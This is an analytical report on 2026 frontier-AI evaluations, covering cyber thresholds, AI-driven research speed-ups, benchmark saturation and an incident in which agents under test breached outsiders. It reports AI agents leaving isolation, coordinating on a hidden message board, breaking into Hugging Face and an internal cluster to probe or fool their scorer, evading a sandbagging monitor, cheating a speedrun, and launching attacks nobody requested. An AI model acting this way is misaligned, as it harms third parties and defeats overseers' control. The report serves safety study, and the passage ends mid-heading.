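Other tests also showed a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
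| OpenAI's test of breaking software like that used in its internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Reverse engineering, solved within four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Deciding whether these results met the threshold still took judgement. One way to meet it is to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described in detail successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests added browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges and never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Someone who read "many" and "hardened" strictly could have put Astra just below Critical. OpenAI also withheld the names of the products, which was reasonable because their makers might not have fixed the flaws yet, but outsiders therefore can't check how well protected the products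 were.

Even so, the case for Critical in September was far stronger than the case for High in February. In February OpenAI had relied on proxies, but by September it had working attacks on real products and only had to generalise from them. AISI later found that Astra could take over the hardened Zero Energy network every time, which also supports the case for Critical, although that network had no active defenders.

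The declaration itself did not halt anything. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and the release began two days later. The most disruptive delays had come in August, when the company was still unsure whether Astra had reached the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have kept training and testing the model for weeks without the stricter controls.

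The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, which OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to make. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may wrongly slow, pause or stop tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security.

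Restricting users doesn't prevent attacks that the model starts on its own. AISI reported in September that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out simulated attacks nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own tests had produced the opposite ranking. When OpenAI gave the models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These results depend heavily on the situation, so neither set of tests gives a good estimate of how often the models would attack in ordinary use.

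### Anthropic's case for staying below the line

For most of 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed its AI-research threshold, because they could not replace its researchers and had not doubled the pace of progress.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up greatly before AI could do all of it.

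In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and did not cross the threshold for acceleration. The first statement only weakly supports the second, since a model that can't replace a researcher may still make one much faster. In the Opus 5.5 system card, published on 22 September, the company again found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. But according to Zvi, it also estimated in that card that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5.

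### What METR measured

By then METR was already working inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates this work to 12 August to 29 October. Four METR researchers examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, training and computing data, and internal analyses. They also conducted about 15 interviews. METR published its findings on 5 November.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark will be about

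1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This is the same kind of curve that METR fits to get time horizons, but with ability and difficulty in place of task length. Given enough overlapping results, a computer can find the values of C, D and a that fit best. An easy benchmark taken by old and middling models, and a hard one taken by middling and new models, together link the old models to the new ones.

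METR then compared how fast Anthropic's models rose on the index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, which is the figure mentioned earlier. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, they would now be rising by 19.

The result depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reported that three such models finished training between July and October. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at the released models could still argue this.

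METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. If the normal rate in the example were 12 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 points would be a speed-up of only 1.6 times. But METR also noted that the pace could still increase as AI takes over more of the research. Its overall judgement of a twofold speed-up, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3, applies only to well-specified tasks.

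### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Models can improve faster because a company uses more computing power, hires more people or finds a more productive method, and none of these requires AI to do research. METR was confident that training compute had not caused the current acceleration, since it had not been growing faster than before. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It also thought that other causes had contributed substantially in late 2025.

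In interviews, staff told METR that AI mainly helped researchers and rarely made important contributions on its own. They also claimed a twelvefold gain in productivity, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this claim as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. For example, if code takes a twelfth of the time to write but experiments run no faster, researchers will spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

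These estimates surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Zvi writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The estimates are therefore unlikely to simply reflect what METR expected to find.

However, readers have to take much of the attribution on trust because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, which is about 100 pages long. METR could still disclose what kinds of data it had seen and whether a conclusion depended on redacted material, as several did. Anthropic had also refused a few requests for data. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

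METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it needs their cooperation for this kind of work, which raises a question about its independence. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project. The co-author declined, and METR disclosed the offer. METR's updated rules would require anyone in that position to step aside.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

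METR's Ajeya Cotra thought so, as mentioned earlier. Her reading is natural if the threshold requires a rough doubling that AI probably caused.

The answer is less clear if AI alone must account for a full doubling. If the old pace is 1, a pace of 1.9 adds 0.9. AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6. It is also unclear whether any AI-driven doubling was "sustained", the word Anthropic used in September. If AI's share was smaller in late 2025 and has grown since, such a doubling may have lasted only a few months.

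METR also published a review of Anthropic's August risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR read both the public and private versions and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". People who relied on the public version would therefore have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than it was.

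Anthropic did not dispute the main findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions as commercially necessary but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement, in which he promised a company report within weeks on where Anthropic stood relative to its own policy.

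Anthropic did apply the threshold later that month, based on a forecast about future models, according to the company filing Zinner reported on. The forecast meant Anthropic didn't have to settle whether the current figure was 1.7 or 2. If the pace is rising, having the safeguards ready by the time it doubles matters more than knowing the exact month that will happen.

Anthropic handled its uncertainty differently from OpenAI. OpenAI applied its High safeguards in February because it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the hacking threshold. Anthropic admitted the same month that ruling out its research threshold was becoming very difficult, but until November it kept finding that its models had not crossed it. It took some precautions in the meantime, such as its report on sabotage risk. The difference may be partly because a hacking threshold has a clear worst case and obvious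 safeguards, while faster research is also something AI companies want.

### What the sceptics doubt

Some critics attribute recent progress to huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. This is a good reason to doubt that progress will stay fast, but a weaker objection to METR's finding, because steadily growing inputs can explain steady progress but not a doubling of its pace. The critics would need to show that some other input grew faster than before or became more productive, and the data needed to check this are mostly redacted.

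Others say there is too little evidence to judge. Mother Jones quoted a sceptic who said METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Later in November, OpenAI published research with richer data. On a measure similar to METR's, its models' rate of progress had increased only slightly, although its staff found AI assistance valuable and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. The two companies' rates of progress may really differ, or one of the measurements may be misleading. Until other people can examine Anthropic's data, OpenAI's result is a good reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

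OpenAI's finding is consistent with its September decision that Astra was below High for self-improvement. In one test behind that decision, Astra had to find real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments that had taken researchers hours or days to fix. It solved 78% of the 41 problems, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold. With so few problems, though, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%.

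The possibility of sandbagging makes a low score like this harder to trust. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it sandbagged covertly. This weakens any conclusion that depends on Astra's failures, although it isn't evidence that Astra sandbagged on the research tests. The finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity doesn't have this problem, because it depends on attacks that worked.

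A doubled pace doesn't necessarily lead to runaway growth either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models do more research work, the extra work increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first step. On the second, he argues that research has roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in computing power, which rules out the strictest view, that a shortage of computing power would cancel out any gain in labour. But a shortage could still slow progress later. He now expects AI research to be fully automated much sooner, but is only moderately more inclined to expect runaway growth afterwards.

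### Biology: a trial instead of a test

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons require similar judgements. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. The company treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how its refusals are scored. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge and an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra answered 63% correctly, but it had refused many questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI treats Astra as High in this area as a precaution and says that laboratory studies could still change that classification.

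Such studies can show whether people accomplish more in a laboratory with a model's help, which a benchmark can't. A novice may misunderstand good advice, trust bad advice or lack the manual skill to follow either. A randomised trial assigns participants by chance to work with or without the model, so a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the model rather than to differences between the participants.

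Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus, with or without AI models. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people with AI and five without.

The result is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, a fear that high scores on written questions might have raised. It can't rule out a smaller effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, this trial would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group. We also can't learn much about CB-2 from a trial with novices, since people trying to design a new weapon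 would probably be experts.

Trial results also arrive late, because researchers have to recruit people, train them in safety, wait for cells to grow and analyse the data. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and companies had released several newer ones by the time the study came out. A similar trial begun on the day of Astra's release would probably have ended after OpenAI had its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI had tested by 1 December.

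## How quickly do tests go out of date, and what can replace them?

Automatic tests give results much sooner than laboratory trials, but many now stop being informative within about a year because models solve nearly all the tasks.

### How long a hard test lasts

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that in September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the set saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026, about three months before the set was saturated, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems.

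Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose even faster. The best score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026 and 62.7% on 3 September, using the harness that ARC Prize prefers for comparing models. Much of the rise came between one model and its successor. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July and solved five tasks that every earlier model had failed. A test that all current models fail may therefore go out of date within a few months.

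METR released a larger suite of software tasks on 29 January 2026, but by 8 May, just over three months later, the suite could no longer reliably measure the best model.

A saturated test, one that is too easy for the leading models, can still show how quickly open-weight models are catching up, but it can't rule out a dangerous ability in the newest model.

### How fast a result ages

Press reports on the November update by Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month-old result understates the current horizon by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. The error would be smaller at the long-run pace METR reported in January, one doubling every 196 days (about 6.4 months).

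| Age of the result | Understatement, doubling every 3.6 months | Understatement, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

The same formula shows how long a new suite can last. If its longest tasks take a person L hours and the best model has a horizon of H hours, the horizon reaches L after d × log₂(L/H) months. Doubling the length of the longest tasks therefore adds 3.6 months. Suppose testers start building a suite of 200-hour tasks when the best horizon is 40 hours. The horizon will reach 200 hours in 3.6 × log₂(5), or about 8.4 months. If the suite takes five months to build, as AISI's Zero Energy range did, testers will have less than three and a half months to use it. The usable time will be even shorter in practice, because a suite stops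 giving a reliable upper limit before the horizon reaches the length of its longest tasks.

The pace at which time horizons grow is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. An error that size equals more than four months of progress at the current pace, so a new measurement could be as wrong as one that is four months out of date.

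This is a blogger's analysis, with code written almost entirely by AI, and it doesn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals. If METR did, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than measured, and the true pace would be even faster.

### What a harder suite costs

METR has offered experts $200 to $350 an hour to work on its tasks. At those rates, three human attempts at one 200-hour task would cost $120,000 to $210,000. About half of the human attempts on METR's earlier HCAST tasks succeeded. If the success rate were the same for the 200-hour task and failed attempts took just as long, timing three successful attempts would cost about twice as much.

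Doubling the length of the longest tasks doubles the cost of timing them but extends the test's useful life by only 3.6 months. To keep the same number of tasks ahead of the models, testers would have to spend about ten times as much each year as they did the year before.

For a non-profit, $120,000 is a lot of money, but for an AI company it is very little. OpenAI reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices it charges customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day, which adds up to $120,000 in just over five days.

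More money won't shorten a 200-hour task, though. It takes one person five full working weeks, during which the horizon grows by about a quarter. Testers can have people work on different tasks at the same time, but anyone who can complete a five-week research project probably has a good job and can't easily take five weeks off. Contracts, failed attempts and repairs to faulty tasks add more weeks.

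Testers have to time people on each task only once, but they have to pay for new agent runs with every model. METR allowed up to $10,000 per run on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. At that price, six attempts at each of ten long tasks would cost $600,000 per model.

Staff time is limited too. METR warns that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and in May it listed three recent models without a time horizon, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

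The delay is longer still when a company uses a model internally before releasing it, as with the three unreleased Anthropic models that The Indian Express described. If a company uses a model for four months before release and outside testers need another month to publish a result, then at the current pace the longest horizon inside the company could be 2.6 times the published one. The models already in use inside the company matter most for a threshold on automated AI research.

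### Predicting the horizon from other tests

The quickest substitute is to estimate a model's time horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which requires only existing benchmark results. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb for this. In METR's sample, every five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, these rates mean that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months and every 3.7 months, respectively. The second figure is close to the 3.6 months reported from METR's new suite. However, the two versions use different benchmarks, and some of OpenAI's are its own, so the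 gap doesn't show that OpenAI is improving faster than the industry.

Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to the working week reported in the press for Astra, assuming both figures refer to 50% success. An index can therefore give a useful early estimate within days of a model's release, at almost no extra cost.

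But estimating the newest model's horizon means extending the rule beyond the models that METR could measure well. Suppose a new model scores 15 points higher than the last model measured reliably. At five points per doubling, its horizon is eight times as long. If a doubling actually takes seven points at that level, its horizon is only 4.4 times as long. To check which rate is right, testers would have to run the long tasks they were hoping to avoid.

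An index also averages over many skills. A developer could train a model heavily on finding software flaws without raising its overall score much, and a prediction based on the index would miss the ability testers were worried about. Indices are therefore more useful for deciding which models to test first than for ruling out specific abilities.

### Records of real work

Companies can also get evidence from the work they already give to agents. OpenAI's researchers delegate thousands of tasks to agents, and many involve the kind of work covered by the company's self-improvement thresholds. Nobody has to invent these tasks for a test, and they tend to get harder as researchers trust the agents with more.

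In September OpenAI described how it turns these records into success rates. An AI classifier reviews a session for evidence of whether the agent did what the researcher asked. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain. The November update reports that agents' unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

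The rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that serve models to users. This variation makes the overall trend hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed which types of work they delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement.

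Agents' overall success rate can rise substantially without any improvement in the agents, if researchers change the mix of tasks they delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks, and researchers delegate only these two kinds. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from about 30% to about 47%.

The bias could also go the other way. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over the year, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improved. The company could largely settle this by publishing the success rate recalculated for March's mix of tasks.

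Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes causes a similar problem. If a fifth of the tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI doesn't say in its posts how many tasks it left out.

OpenAI also surveyed its staff about the agents, and according to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The question closely follows OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which also refers to a mid-career engineer. Taken at face value, the answers put the newest model above that threshold, whereas OpenAI had judged Astra to be below it in September. But the survey recorded only 28 people's preferences and didn't measure how much more they got done.

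In another survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is as productive as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). Anthropic's staff claimed a twelvefold gain. Both figures come from asking people who use AI all day, but the lower one may be more reliable, because people usually think harder about a gain when they have to say what they would give up for it.

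Records of this kind are good evidence about AI research but can't replace every test. They don't cover tasks that a company's staff wouldn't ordinarily do, such as breaking into banks or designing pathogens. They also start only once people are using the model, which is too late to decide whether to allow internal use. And the company that keeps the records decides what to publish.

### Is real work thirty times harder?

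Naam thinks records of real work show that the benchmark charts are badly wrong. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published similar data for one period when it introduced its Gemini Argon model. Estimates that convert index scores into METR's 80% time horizon are roughly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, 41 times the Google figure. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the real-work horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

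Part of the gap comes from whose time the figures refer to. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers in its earlier comparison. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a 33-fold gap shrinks to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. Naam puts this difference at tenfold at most, which would leave a gap of about threefold. This correction is rough because the 5-to-18 range comes from a few issues in one organisation's code, and OpenAI's classifier estimates human times rather than measuring them.

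The comparison also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a known solution, while a busy researcher may ask for something vague or impossible. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to try to allow for this and for faults in agents' tools. It is harder to correct for help that an agent may not have needed. A researcher who sees an agent going slowly in the wrong direction will often step in, and nobody then learns whether the agent would have recovered. OpenAI wrote in September that people had intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

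The standard for success probably explains much of the rest, especially at 80%. Suppose that 15% of the solutions that pass an automatic test are useless in practice, whatever the length of the task. For 80% of an agent's work to be usable, it would have to pass 94% of the tests (0.80/0.85). On METR's curve with a typical slope (b = 0.6), agents reach 94% only on tasks a fifth as long as those on which they reach 80%. The same rate of useless solutions would shorten the 50% horizon by only a third. If half of all passing solutions were useless, as METR found when maintainers reviewed code for SWE-bench, no agent could reach 80% on real work of any length.

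A fivefold reduction from stricter standards and a sevenfold reduction from faster people would together explain a 35-fold gap. The benchmark and the records could therefore both be accurate about the same agent, but nobody has measured both reductions on the same tasks.

Whether the gap is widening depends partly on the success rate. Suppose METR's curve applies to OpenAI's data, with the middle of each group of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The published success rates then imply these horizons:

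| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is slower than on METR's suite but still very fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which supports Naam's point. Each month's curve is fitted to only two success rates, and the 80% figures lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. Still, the pattern makes sense if agents are getting better at long tasks while the causes of failure on short ones, such as vague requests and broken tools, stay much the same.

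Naam is therefore right that companies can't yet leave agents alone with a day's work and expect it to be done. But his figures are weaker evidence against a rapid speed-up in AI research. A researcher who runs several agents at once can throw away bad results, so agents that succeed half the time may still help a great deal, as long as checking their work takes much less time than doing it.

### Measuring progress in money

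METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, avoids some of these problems. An agent can't run out of tasks on the NanoGPT speedrun, because it can always try to make the training faster. Volunteers also publish their results, which serve as the human comparison, so METR doesn't have to pay anyone to spend weeks on a timed attempt.

METR had to estimate what the volunteers' work was worth, so it interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each improvement. The two methods roughly agreed. Most of the volunteers' time went into ideas that failed, which published records rarely show. METR valued the whole human effort at about $250,000. The best agent was better value than a person only up to a budget of $3,300, which would buy 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed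 wage.

METR learned things from reading the agents' ideas that a score alone would not have shown. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas could in principle go into the project, but most were only small changes to settings. He called one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one". Agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, so reviewers still had to check the apparent gains.

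The speedrun will also go out of date, because each record makes the next 1% improvement harder to find. A newer model that starts from a later record therefore faces a harder problem than an older model did. Testers can start every model from the same version, as METR did with a record from March 2026, but later models may have been trained on the improvements made since then. A few more contests of this kind would help, especially ones whose records stay private.

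The expenditure horizon also covers only agents working alone. At OpenAI, the heaviest users' daily spending on agents is about seven times the best expenditure horizon. Newer models may be better value, but people probably also get more out of an agent by choosing what it works on and stopping it when it gets stuck. METR suggests that people and AI together should do better than either alone, but notes that in its earlier work people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it. Testing this would require a controlled experiment in which researchers do the same kind of work with and without AI, which METR considers very worthwhile but hard to organise.

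### Tests written by AI

If writing tasks takes too long, testers could ask models to write them. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of the November results. Choosing what to test is hard for a model to learn because a bad evaluation may look fine until someone relies on it.

Models can still speed up parts of the work. Once a tester has designed one good task, a model could produce 50 variants, set up the software for each, and check the instructions for mistakes. Some hard tasks are also easy to create by starting from the answer. For example, a model can plant a subtle fault in a working program and keep the original as the answer, even if it couldn't find such a fault itself. This would give testers plenty of new tasks that no model has memorised.

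Fifty variants of one idea are not 50 independent tasks, and planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Asking a model to write the tests for its successor is also risky, because if both have the same blind spot, neither the tasks nor the results will reveal it. For now, a few people have to decide what to test, and their time is the hardest requirement to reduce.

### Evaluators inside the company

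Testers can avoid much of the delay by working inside the company, where they can see a model before its release. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it is letting six METR employees work in its offices and talk to its researchers much as its own staff do. The arrangement is ongoing, unlike METR's 11-week investigation of the pace of research at Anthropic. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% in 11 weeks, so evaluators who leave after each report soon fall behind again.

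People inside a company can also collect evidence that outside tests don't provide. They can compare a model's scores with its record in daily use, ask researchers why an agent failed, and check whether the company ran a test with an unusually small budget. If OpenAI gave evaluators its full task records, for example, they could work out how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from researchers delegating different tasks.

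Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR did not have unrestricted access during its investigation, but that Anthropic shared much more than METR had expected. That is encouraging, but Anthropic still decided how much to share. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners, who have a legal right to inspect a bank even if the bank objects. METR's access, however, depends on company policy, and Anthropic could withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

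Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also find it harder to criticise them. Mother Jones notes that in May METR acknowledged some of its employees "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". At the time of its November report, none of them owned shares in Anthropic. Friendships in a field this small are much harder to regulate than shares and job offers, where rules are fairly easy to write and enforce.

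Naam would rather have companies publish their data, as OpenAI has begun to do, so that anyone can check the conclusions. He could make his critique only because OpenAI and Google had released their success rates, and nobody outside Anthropic can examine the evidence it redacted. OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to track and report how much AI is speeding up their research. Published data and embedded evaluators would work better together, since outsiders can check the calculations, but only someone with access to the original records can check that the company hasn't left out unfavorable ones.

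## How did tests of AI agents come to harm outsiders?

Between April and November 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly reached computers belonging to people uninvolved in the tests, and in several cases broke into them. Most of the agents were taking cyber evaluations, which OpenAI and AISI ran with safeguards switched off so that refusals and filters would not lower the scores. This left the evaluation environment as the main barrier between agents capable of hacking and outside computers.

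### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specific software flaw and retrieve a hidden flag. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this as routine testing to measure the models' underlying cyber abilities.

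OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July they began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software, and some found a way to access the internet. OpenAI later invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board by 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those 700 were at most a few per cent of the total.

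Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. A separate investigation began on 19 July after an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's network, where agents had by then gained control of a research cluster. Staff connected the two events on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

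OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. During training in May, agents began exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and an internal team noticed both late that month. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After agents crashed the software service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the board. The leaders handling the incident did not realise what the messages meant. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

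### What the agents were after

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) largely adopts the simplest explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR and Redwood reached a different conclusion. According to the summary of their investigation by Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's member of the team, the agents had a way to produce the correct flag for any task within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained by exploiting the intended flaw.

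They therefore spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked or to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to find clues in the records of other ExploitGym runs. METR used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that 97 of them were after the scorer's code or information about it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

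The difference between these accounts affects how testers can prevent breakouts. If agents break out only to find answers, testers can use tasks whose answers exist nowhere else. That would not have stopped these agents, which already had the answers and broke out to find out how the scorer would judge them.

Faulty tasks also played a large part. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and at least some of these were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that the overwhelming majority of agents active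 on the board had impossible tasks, but a number had tasks they could have solved.

Agents also influenced one another. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that attacking an outside company went beyond their task, and one called it "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Some damaged their own chances by running risky experiments to help the group. None of this required hostility towards Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

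METR's findings have limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and agreed with them beforehand on seven questions to answer. Their scope didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own analysis. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the team doesn't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm this.

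OpenAI concluded that the incident resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. Later incidents make the combination look less rare than OpenAI suggested.

### One testing firm, several breaches

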